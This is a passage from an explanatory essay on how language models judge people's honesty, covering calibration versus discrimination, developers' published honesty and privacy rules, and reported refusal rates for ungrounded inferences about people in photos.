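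Kang and colleagues treated a crowd's impressions of personality as the correct answers. That is reasonable for judging how someone comes across, but poor for judging accusations. If most of the crowd believed a false rumor, the rumor would count as true, and a model that repeated it would count as well calibrated.

Even an agreed standard wouldn't be enough. If exactly 80% of choir treasurers were honest, a model could give each one an 80% chance of being honest and be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell the honest ones from the dishonest ones. Its confidence would be the same whether it was right or wrong, so researchers also measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

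A better approach is to replace the judgment with a prediction that can be checked later. "She will repay the loan by June" is closer to what the lender needs to know than "She is honest", and the lender can check it in June. A bank with records of thousands of loans can calibrate predictions like that. A chatbot with only two notices about her still has no basis for such a prediction, but the user can at least see what evidence is missing.

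### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that under the company's document, the Model Spec, it is better for a model to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. OpenAI says it trained Astra on the Spec using a large and varied set of examples to develop judgment that carries over to new situations.

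Anthropic tests whether its models are honest as part of checking that they follow its constitution. According to hugobowne's summary of one such test in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic takes honesty to mean that a model should assert only what it believes to be true, express appropriate uncertainty, avoid guessing when its confidence is low, and avoid creating false impressions through framing. A model would violate the last requirement by saying "I can't discuss the allegations against her" when there are no allegations. Anthropic also tests whether models resist false premises, such as the one in "Why was she dismissed?" when she wasn't.

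These principles apply to every subject, and "appropriate uncertainty" does not specify how sure a model must be before it calls someone dishonest. OpenAI has narrower rules about real people. ChatGPT agent should not search online for personal data that people expect to stay private, or try to infer it. It refused 98.5% of the privacy-invading tasks in OpenAI's test. It should also refuse to make important decisions about housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive personal data, and it passed all ten manual tests of this. Neither rule clearly protects the treasurer from a letting agent, because her notices are public and contain nothing sensitive.

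The rule that best fits her case is about photographs. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for "ungrounded inferences", conclusions that the information provided doesn't justify. One of its examples is the question "who is more dangerous?" about a picture of people. In the April 2025 system card, OpenAI reported how often three models correctly refused.

| Model | Ordinary requests | Requests designed to get around the rule |
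|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95% | 82% |
| o3 | 99% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 81% |

The o3 model gave wrong answers to a third of the PersonQA questions but almost always refused to judge a stranger from a photo. It had learned to decline one kind of question about people but not others that it couldn't answer. The photo test may also be easier, because a model can learn that no photo shows whether someone is dangerous, whereas a text about a person sometimes does.

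A developer could run a similar test with short texts in place of photos. Some texts would be as uninformative as the treasurer's notices, and others would report a conviction or an inquiry that cleared someone. A model would fail if it always declined to judge or always gave a verdict.
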